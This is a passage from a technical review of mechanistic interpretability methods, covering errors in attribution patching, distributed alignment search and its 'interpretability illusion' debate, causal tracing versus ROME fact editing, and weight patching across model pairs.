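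The accuracy of attribution patching depends partly on which score is used. If the logit difference responds linearly to the hypothetical patch that raises it from −4 to 1, attribution patching estimates that change exactly. But the probability curve is nearly flat at −4, so the estimated rise in probability is 0.09 when the true rise is 0.71. For the log probability, the estimated rise is about a third too large.

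Attribution patching uses the gradient of the score to estimate a swap's effect, so it can fail altogether with two scores. Interchange intervention accuracy changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. KL divergence from the clean run is at its minimum in the clean run itself, so its gradient there is zero. If a researcher used KL divergence when copying corrupted activations into a clean run, attribution patching would therefore assign no effect to any component.

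### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. (This is Luyang Zhang; Nanda's co-author is Fred Zhang.) They split the error into two parts:

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation, so the first part measures how the slope changes in the direction of the patch. They found that this curvature comes mainly from the layers after the patched component, not from the component's own activation function (the local curvature). Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with local curvature made them far worse.

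Their own correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. A finer-grained version divides the patch into several small steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
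| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

For Pythia, the patch was so large that the one-step correction overshot and doubled the error. The errors were largest for factual recall, but the tasks are not directly comparable because Zhang and Wang exchanged names in the IOI prompts and replaced the third token with a random one in the factual prompts. They also scored the log-probability of the right token, so some of the error may come from the final softmax. Researchers who use logit difference might see less error.

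The factual results also cast doubt on curvature as the main problem. With enough steps, the correction should approach the exact effect. But on Gemma-2-2B it was still 40.7% off after five steps, and integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points along the way, was 40.6% off. Either the score changes very abruptly between the steps, or something other than curvature makes these estimates differ from the exact measurements.

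Errors in the estimated size of an effect matter less to a researcher who only wants a list of candidates. Attribution patching placed 19 of GPT-2's 20 most important IOI heads in its own top 20. Zhang and Wang look closely at head 4.11, which helps detect the repeated name. Exact patching ranked it 7th, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The correction raised it to 12th. Agreement across whole rankings was weaker, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.72.

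Relevance patching changes the gradient instead of adding a second-order term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the method as multiplying δ by a gradient from a replacement model, which computes the same outputs as the original but uses different backward-pass rules for steps such as activation functions and normalisation.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact runs

Zhang and Wang's correction requires two backward passes for each component, while an exact patched run requires one forward pass. Exact patching therefore seems to take less compute and give more accurate results for a short list of components with doubtful estimates. A follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), patches such components exactly and also uses the results to improve the estimates for unpatched components.

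This works because, on a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. The method patches a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error of their estimates, and adds it to every estimate that remains unchecked. The rest of the computing budget goes to exact runs for the components with the largest estimates. With 256 exact measurements per layer, out of up to 14,336 neurons, the average error in Gemma-2-9B was 17% to 26% lower than when the same computing time went entirely to checking the largest estimates.

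The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings. The gain is mostly in the many small effects, since both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons.

A component's error also tends to recur across prompts for the same task. For factual recall in two Qwen models, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in the components' average effects by 75% to 79%, with no exact runs on the new prompts. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. The researchers attribute this failure to having again measured mainly components with large estimates. Where the correction helped, they project that an analysis would need 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the correction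 requires.

### A model on which the estimate fails

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared attribution patching with exact patching on two models that control robots. They altered the written instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and scored the error in the model's predicted movement. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.946 in NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero.

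Even the high correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size, because halving every estimate wouldn't change it. It also covers only some layers. Wulff and Cangelosi chose these partly by using the attribution results, so they could have missed layers that attribution patching wrongly rated as unimportant.

In π0.5, the estimates were usually too small, especially in the early layers, where the effect of a patch passes through more of the network before it reaches the output. The worst errors were in four layers where attribution patching got the direction of the effect wrong, predicting one close to zero or slightly positive when exact patching found a strongly negative one. Leaving these cases out raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show why attribution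 patching is reliable in one and not in the other. A researcher who wants to use it on a new model first has to compare some of its estimates with exact runs, including runs at sites that it rates as unimportant.

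## Swapping only part of an activation

A layer, attention head or neuron is the wrong unit to swap if the network spreads each variable over many neurons and uses each neuron for several variables. Suppose that two neurons together store the variables p and q:

n₁ = 0.8p − 0.6q

n₂ = 0.6p + 0.8q

A researcher wants to copy p from a source input into a base input and leave q alone.

| State | n₁ | n₂ | p | q |
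|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Source | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Base, with n₁ from the source | 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 0.8 |
| Base, with p from the source | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Copying the first neuron overshoots p and nearly erases q, and copying both neurons reproduces the source. No choice of neurons gives the last row. But the weighted sum 0.8n₁ + 0.6n₂ recovers p exactly. Such a sum corresponds to a direction in activation space, and several directions span a subspace. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks generally store their variables this way. If that is right, researchers should swap directions or subspaces instead of neurons.

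### Rotate, swap, rotate back

A distributed interchange intervention performs such a swap in three steps:

1. Run the network on both inputs and multiply the activation at the site by a rotation matrix R. Each new coordinate is a weighted sum of all the neurons.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the source, and keep the others.
3. Multiply the result by R⁻¹, which turns it back into neuron values, and let the network finish its run on the base input.

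Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, give a general formula for any number of sources. With one source it becomes

h_new = R⁻¹( Proj₀(R h_base) + Proj₁(R h_source) )

where Proj₁ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the rest to zero, and Proj₀ does the opposite. If R changes nothing, this is an ordinary swap of neurons. If the researcher swaps every coordinate, R makes no difference and the result is an ordinary patch of the whole activation.

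For a single direction v of length 1, the formula simplifies to

h_new = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

In the example, v is (0.8, 0.6). The base has the value 0 along v and the source has the value 5, so the swap adds 5v, or (4, 3), to the base state (−3, 4). This gives (1, 7), as in the last row of the table.

In a real network, R is not known in advance. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to learn it. The researcher performs the distributed swap on many pairs of inputs, and gradient descent adjusts R to raise the probability that the network gives to the answer predicted by the proposed algorithm. The network's own weights stay fixed. In a small network trained on hierarchical equality (the task with two pairs of shapes), they found an exact match with the obvious algorithm, but only in directions that spanned multiple neurons.

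With DAS, the researcher must choose in advance how many coordinates each variable occupies. For an activation with 1,024 numbers, an exhaustive search would require training a rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. Wu and colleagues developed a version called Boundless DAS that learns the size along with the rotation. At first, each coordinate takes a weighted mixture of its base and source values. During training, the weights gradually shift until every coordinate comes from one input or the other.

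### Price brackets in Alpaca

In 2023, Wu and colleagues applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that Stanford researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA to follow instructions. This was an early attempt to match an algorithm to a general-purpose language model; earlier studies had used small models trained for one task. Alpaca's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so the rotation alone has 16.8 million parameters.

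Alpaca had to say whether a price lay within a bracket. If the bracket ran from $1.30 to $8.55, the correct answer was "Yes" for $3.50 and "No" for $9.50. The researchers excluded very narrow and very wide brackets because Alpaca made too many errors on them, and it was right 85% of the time on the rest. The researchers proposed four algorithms that each solve the task perfectly, and looked for each algorithm's intermediate variables in seven of the model's 32 layers.

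| What the algorithm stores | Best interchange intervention accuracy | Approximate baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower bound | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| The same, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the bracket | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The bracket itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The baseline uses a random rotation instead of a learned one. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the price against the bounds. Each score is the best across three training runs and all the layers and token positions they tried, so it is somewhat inflated. But they chose the scores for the two algorithms that failed in the same way.

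The more convincing evidence is that the learned directions transferred. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation for the first algorithm on the bracket from $5.49 to $8.49, where its accuracy was 94%, then tested it on the bracket from $2.51 to $5.51, where it was 95%. For the second algorithm, accuracy was still 83% when they put irrelevant text before the instruction, and when they changed the answers to "True" and "False". They also trained a rotation on a LLaMA model with random weights. Its accuracy was up to 69%, barely above the 66% from always predicting the most common answer, and fell to 0% in every transfer test.

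Two results are harder to interpret. The best score, 0.90, is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. And on 1,000 examples that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the swaps still gave the algorithm's answer up to 71% of the time. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on those examples and narrowly misses the right output. It could also mean that a trained swap pushes Alpaca towards the right answer more strongly than its own computation does.

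### A mixture of two irrelevant neurons

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that swapping values along a learned direction can produce the predicted output even if the model doesn't use that direction. The swap works only if the two inputs have different values along the direction and changing the value can affect the output. A direction can meet both conditions without carrying the variable, because a different component of the direction can satisfy each one.

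They show this with a network of three hidden neurons that simply copies its input x to its output y:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The first neuron is disconnected, because it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it weren't. Only the third neuron carries x to the output.

In this example, the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. The illusory direction is an equal mixture of the first two neurons, (1, 1, 0)/√2.

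| What is copied from the source | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h₃ | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| The mixture of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| All three neurons | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The inputs differ along the mixture only because h₁ differs. The formula for a single direction spreads this difference equally over both neurons, which raises h₂ to 2, a value it never has on any input. Because h₂ counts twice in the output, the output rises by 4, exactly as much as when we swap the neuron that the network uses. This is the kind of hidden pathway that Grant and colleagues describe, and here a swap between two natural inputs activates it.

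### A direction in GPT-2's eighth layer

An MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values, then multiplies them by a matrix, W_out, to produce 768 numbers for the residual stream. The null space of W_out therefore has at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They swapped activations between prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In both prompts, John then gives something to Mary, so the correct answer is "Mary". If a swap reverses the S-inhibition heads' signal about the position of the repeated name, the model should answer "John" instead. They scored each swap by how much it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the original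 difference. A score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

The layer 8 MLP was a promising place to look. It lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after that layer, both at the last token.

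| What is swapped | Fall in logit difference | Share of answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

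Copying a single direction in the MLP removes nearly half of the logit difference, while copying the entire MLP, including that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction on names, objects and sentence templates not used in training, so overfitting does not explain the result. They also found the illusion with subspaces of 100 dimensions.

They propose two checks, which both begin by splitting the direction into a part in the null space of W_out and a remainder:

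- **Remove the disconnected part and repeat the swap.** If the direction is genuine, the effect should survive. In the MLP it fell from 46.7% to 13.5%.
- **Compare how much the inputs differ along each part.** In the MLP, the disconnected part distinguished the two name orders much better than the part that can affect the output.

The direction in the residual stream did much better. Every part of the residual stream is read by some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if the three name movers do not read it when computing where to attend. Removing the disconnected part of the direction barely reduced the effect. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-inhibition heads write to the learned direction, as the known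 circuit would predict.

Makelov and colleagues expect illusory directions in almost any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden values will usually reflect the signal between those components, which supplies the disconnected part. W_out can produce any vector in the residual stream, so some pattern of hidden values will also imitate the signal, which supplies the dormant part. Neither part requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They also found illusory directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where a swap could change the city the model gave for a landmark, although copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect.

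They advise searching for directions in the residual stream, which every update at a position has to pass through, and supporting a successful swap with evidence about which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and the rest of the Alpaca study team, joined by two colleagues, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that the phenomenon is common, but they consider it a fact about the geometry of representations rather than an illusion.

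They begin with the check that removes the disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron carries the input, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Increasing h₃ by 2 and reducing h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, and (0, 0, 1) lies partly along this combination. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The check therefore seems to reject the neuron that the network uses.

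However, this result depends on the length of the remaining part, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to 1 before the swap. In this network, rescaling restores the whole effect, and the output becomes 5. (According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite.) Rescaling doesn't make the check more useful, because the illusory mixture then passes too. The output depends on only one combination of the neurons, so removing the disconnected part always leaves that combination. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine neuron only 20%. The network illustrates well how the problem arises, but it can't validate the check. GPT-2's MLP outputs 768 numbers instead of one, so the same failure need not occur there.

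Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that a network's activations on real inputs can vary along directions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which lies along those ignored directions. The existence of this part alone is not evidence against a direction; what matters is how much of the effect depends on that part.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, while the model gets 91.6% of them right, and they would call this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several components of the IOI circuit contribute to the same signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer on its own, and three with an effect of this size would change it. The size of the logit effect supports Makelov and colleagues,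 because the logit difference would have stayed about the same if the swap had failed.

Researchers still disagree about whether the MLP contains a mechanism whose parts cancel out. Rotating the three-neuron network's hidden layer redescribes the network so that the illusory direction takes the role of the genuine one. Wu and colleagues compare this to computing x as x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that the layer-8 MLP might contain two subspaces with opposite effects, with their swap changing only one. They think this unlikely because strong effects that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and because the illusion appears even with random weights. For GPT-2, redescribing the illusory direction as genuine would also mean mixing the MLP's values with those of other components,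 which seem to have different functions.

The answer depends partly on what the explanation is for. If two effects cancel on every ordinary input, an explanation of how the model answers ordinary prompts can leave them out. They may still be important to someone who wants to know what an intervention or an unusual input could make the model do.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if any reversible function can replace the rotation. The swap has the same three steps: apply the function, exchange the chosen coordinates and apply the inverse.

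They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to any network. Two of the assumptions concern the hidden states:

- **Input-injectivity:** different inputs produce different hidden states, so the states still contain everything about the input.
- **Output-surjectivity:** for every possible output, some hidden state leads to it.

Roughly, these help because a sufficiently complicated function can compute the value of any variable in the algorithm from a hidden state that identifies the input. If every output is reachable, the inverse function can turn the result of a swap into a state that yields the predicted answer. The function then performs the computation that the researcher meant to attribute to the network.

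Their experiments suggest that this is also a practical problem. With non-linear functions, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the IOI task in language models with random weights, and over 80% on hierarchical equality in random networks. They also matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest models in the Pythia family, which can't do the task. In the original DAS experiments, the first layer of the hierarchical-equality network was easier to match than later ones. With more powerful functions, this difference disappeared, so the score no longer helped to locate the computation.

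Restricting the function to a rotation removes this problem. In the Alpaca study's random LLaMA model, the trained rotation found almost nothing, and what it did find failed to transfer. But the restriction assumes that the network stores its variables along straight lines. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways, and a rotation could miss them. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps may overlook real structure, unrestricted maps find structure everywhere, and there is no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy.

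In their experiments, simpler functions became sufficient for a perfect match as the Pythia models trained. This suggests that the complexity required could itself be informative, so a researcher could compare it between a trained model and a random one as well as reporting accuracy.

### Parts with more effect than the whole

Swapping part of a rotated activation can still exaggerate the effect. In GPT-2, swapping along Makelov and colleagues' well-supported direction in the residual stream lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, while swapping the whole residual stream at the same place lowered it by 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) show in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this result is common, and trace most of it to how the directions are trained.

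Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and w the gradient of the score. If the score responds almost linearly to the swap, the effects are

whole state: w · Δ

one direction d: (w · d)(d · Δ)

When the state is divided into perpendicular directions, the effects of swapping each direction separately add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the others together have a negative effect.

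Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this in two dimensions, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along the direction in which the inputs differ. Swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and swapping perpendicular to that halfway direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction has the larger effect because swapping along it also moves the state in the second coordinate, where the inputs do not differ, and not because it isolates the variable better. If w is (0, 1) instead, the output does not depend on the coordinate in which the inputs differ, as in the illusion. Swapping the whole state then has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and the new w still has an effect of 0.5.

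If all pairs of inputs share one direction of change and one gradient, separated by an angle θ, the largest possible effect of a single direction relative to the whole state is

½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers. At that angle, swapping only the best direction would have about 3.3 times the effect of swapping the whole state.

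DAS tends towards such directions because of its training objective. The usual objective, cross-entropy, is zero only when the model gives the desired answer with certainty, so it can keep falling as the effect grows beyond that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. At the last state before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect per model was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large. When they trained from the same starting points with an objective that targets the whole-state effect, the results were typically within about 3% of it.

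Tanyel and Ayvaz found the same inside six smaller models. DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 of those sites, swapping the whole state had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input. Much of the extra effect of DAS came from attention, because a learned direction can make later heads attend more strongly to the patched position than a whole-state swap does. When they held the later attention weights fixed, 58% of the total extra effect disappeared, while whole-state swaps kept 90% of their effect.

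This affects how to read published comparisons. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks that ranks methods by the size of their effects, DAS typically scores 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching. Part of that lead comes from DAS seeking the large effects that the benchmark rewards. In another published result, a direction for sentiment scored 109.8%, where the whole state scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the experiment and got 114.7%, but with an uncertainty range from 85.0% to 137.4%, so the original excess may have been due to chance.

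The problem affects interchange intervention accuracy too, but less. DAS also had significantly higher accuracy than swapping the whole state at about half of the 16,489 sites. Once both reach 100%, accuracy can't distinguish them. The Alpaca study also used cross-entropy, so the same pressure may have contributed to its accuracy of 0.90 in a model that was right 85% of the time.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of swapping the whole state next to that of any learned direction. This takes only a few extra runs and, unlike the check on disconnected parts, also works for non-linear maps. But comparing effect sizes cannot establish whether a direction is the right one, since the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole state and still passed every other test. The comparison also requires inputs that differ only in the variable of interest. In the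 RAVEL benchmark, a method has to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's language, without changing the others. Swapping the whole state is expected to fail there because it copies every attribute, so its effect cannot be used to judge how large the right subspace's effect should be.

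## From a large effect to a claim about location

Suppose that copying an MLP's output from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This swap directly tests only whether the answer depends on information passing through the MLP. Concluding that the MLP works out which city the landmark is in, or that its weights store the fact, requires further premises, because the copied output already reflects the layers before it.

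### A lookup and an amplifier

In a hypothetical model, one MLP looks up the landmark's city and writes a signal that adds 1 to the logit of "Paris". A later MLP amplifies any city signal it receives, adding another 3. The later MLP's weights contain no facts about landmarks. In the Colosseum run, neither MLP adds anything to "Paris".

| Site restored in the Colosseum run | From the lookup | From the amplifier | Total for "Paris" |
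|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the lookup MLP | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Output of the amplifier | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Residual stream after both | 1 | 3 | 4 |

All three sites have large effects, although the model looks up the city at only one of them. The residual stream has as large an effect as the lookup MLP because it contains the outputs of the earlier layers. The amplifier's saved output is large only because the lookup had already succeeded in the clean run.

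Freezing later components, as Meng and colleagues did with MLPs, would not show which component retrieves the fact. If we restore the lookup's output but hold the amplifier at its corrupted value, the total falls from 4 to 1. This drop shows that the amplifier processes the signal, but a researcher could easily mistake the amplifier for the component that retrieves the fact. To claim that a component performs the lookup, a researcher also has to show that its input doesn't already contain the result. In this model, inserting a "Paris" signal into the amplifier's input would produce the same output whichever landmark the prompt named.

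The claim about storage is harder still to test by swapping activations. The clean, corrupted and patched runs all use the same weights, so comparing them can't show what would happen if the weights were different. To test that, researchers have to change the weights, either by editing them or copying them from another model.

### Rank-one editing

After their tracing experiments, Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), a method for changing single facts. It treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a memory that returns a stored value when it receives a matching key. The key k is the input vector to W at the last token of the subject. To change a fact, ROME first uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes W so that it maps k to v.

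The simplest such change is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended, and W′ gives the same result as W for any vector perpendicular to k. The added matrix is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank one. ROME refines this formula with statistics about the keys of other subjects, so that the edit affects those subjects less.

Meng and colleagues used their average traces to choose which layer to edit, and the edits worked well. They took this as support for their claim that middle-layer MLPs store facts. If those weights store a fact, changing them should change the answer. But the edit could also succeed in a layer that had never stored the fact. The method uses gradient descent to find a value v that produces the desired answer, so it may only need a layer where a new value can still influence the output.

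### Tracing and editing the same facts

If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best in the layers where that fact has its largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They started with about a tenth of CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues had built for editing, and kept the 652 facts that the model completed correctly. They then compared two measurements at layers spread across the model:

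- **Tracing effect.** They restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers after adding noise to the subject. They took the largest effect at any token, as a share of the probability lost to the noise.
- **Rewrite score.** They used ROME at one layer to make the model give a false answer, such as "Sweden" for the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid. The score is (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before), where P is the probability of the false answer.

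An edit that raises "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51, for example, scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite. The correlation was −0.13 there and close to zero in most other layers. The researchers also fitted regressions to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
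|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points.

ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects failure in that layer. The last layer is a special case because no later attention can carry a new value from the subject to the end of the prompt. In the other layers, nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

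However, this ceiling can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also measured whether the edit carried over to paraphrases of the prompt. For ROME, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in this score, and the tracing effect added only 2.4 percentage points. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them. It held even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it does not arise only because most facts are spread across many layers.

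### Edits designed to resemble tracing

Writing a false fact into a model is a different task from restoring a true answer, so Hase and colleagues devised four other editing problems to look for a connection between tracing and editing. They tried each problem with four methods: ROME, fine-tuning one layer, fine-tuning five layers, and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its update over several layers. The table gives the range of the layer's share across the four methods and the most that the tracing effect added with any method.

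| Problem | Aim of the edit | Variation explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Give a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
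| Fact forcing | Give the right answer to the noisy prompt | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. For fact forcing, the tracing effect added about 3 points with fine-tuning and less than 1 point with ROME and MEMIT. Even for this problem, always editing an early-to-middle layer would work better than choosing layers from individual traces.

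Fact erasure matters most for the claim about storage, since removing a fact would seem to require finding it. The tracing effect added almost nothing to the prediction of edit success. But the edit only had to lower the probability of the right answer, which it could do by suppressing the answer in a later layer while leaving the stored fact intact. A clean test of storage would have to show that the edit removed the fact from the model.

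### Locating and editing are different questions

Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows which states carry information about a fact as the model processes a prompt, while an editing experiment shows where changing the weights would best alter the answer. They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated over many others, so many layers could be capable of storing a given fact even if only some of them actually do.

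This reply defends the tracing results but weakens the evidence from editing. If ROME works almost as well in layers with small tracing effects, its success in a layer with a large effect is not independent evidence that the fact was stored there. For the same reason, a failed edit would not refute the localisation.

Causal tracing and editing results still show some agreement on average. Hase and colleagues report that ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, and that edits to MLPs work better than edits to attention. Both findings fit the pattern that Meng and colleagues reported. But Meng and colleagues had compared only averages, which can agree even when the traces of individual facts do not predict which layer to edit.

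The null result covers only short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. Traces of single facts are also noisy, which would weaken any real correlation, although the alternative method of locating facts gave no better predictions.

### Copying weights instead of activations

ROME uses gradient descent to create the weights it inserts. *Weight Patching* instead looks for the source of a behaviour by copying weights that training has already produced. It uses pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. It keeps the prompt the same and copies the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron from the instruction-trained model into the base model.

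They used six tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as answering entirely in capital letters. Because the answers are long, no single token can serve as the score. Instead, they ran the trained model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference in its residual stream at a chosen layer and position. This gives a direction v that represents the instruction. The score F is the similarity between v and the model's state at that place, and the effect of a transplant is

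E = (F_patched − F_base) / (F_trained − F_base)

If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the trained model and 0.35 after the transplant, the transplanted weights recover 0.15 of the 0.6 difference, or a quarter. The researchers also copied activations between the two models and scored the results the same way.

In Llama-3.2-3B, on the capital-letters task, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to MLP neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged the trained model's performance, but transplanting those heads into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. Transplanting the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers infer that training wrote the behaviour mainly into the early neurons, and that the heads collect and pass on their signal. In the invented landmark model, the heads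 would correspond to the amplifier.

To check this, they searched for the neurons that supply the 20 highest-ranked heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of 54% of the neurons traced from the best-matching head were also found by copying weights. The average over all 20 heads was 35%, and the results were similar in models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. The overlap supports the proposed chain from neurons to heads, but the two lists are not fully independent, because tracing neurons from the heads depends on the same weight changes and on gradients of the same score.

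Exact weight patching is slow because every neuron needs its own modified model. A full analysis took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient estimate, which works like attribution patching, took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. Its 1,000 highest-ranked neurons matched 80% of the exact list in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one.

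Weight patching comes closer than activation patching to supporting the claim about storage, but it can locate only differences between two models. If both models store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, copying weights between them won't show where. The copied weights also have to work with weights they weren't trained with, much as a patched activation enters a run on a different prompt. The researchers chose the six tasks because the direction v worked reliably on them, so the same division between neurons and heads may not hold for instructions that lack such a direction.

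### What an intervention can support

A claim about location that is right for the prompts tested may not hold for others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy to explain which claims different kinds of evidence can support. The hierarchy has three levels, and evidence at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. The paper's main example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

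| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Can a probe predict refusal from an activation? | The activation contains information about refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activation change how often the model refuses? | The change has this effect on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | The model complied with this harmful prompt. Would it have refused if the activation had been different? | The change would have led to a refusal in this run |

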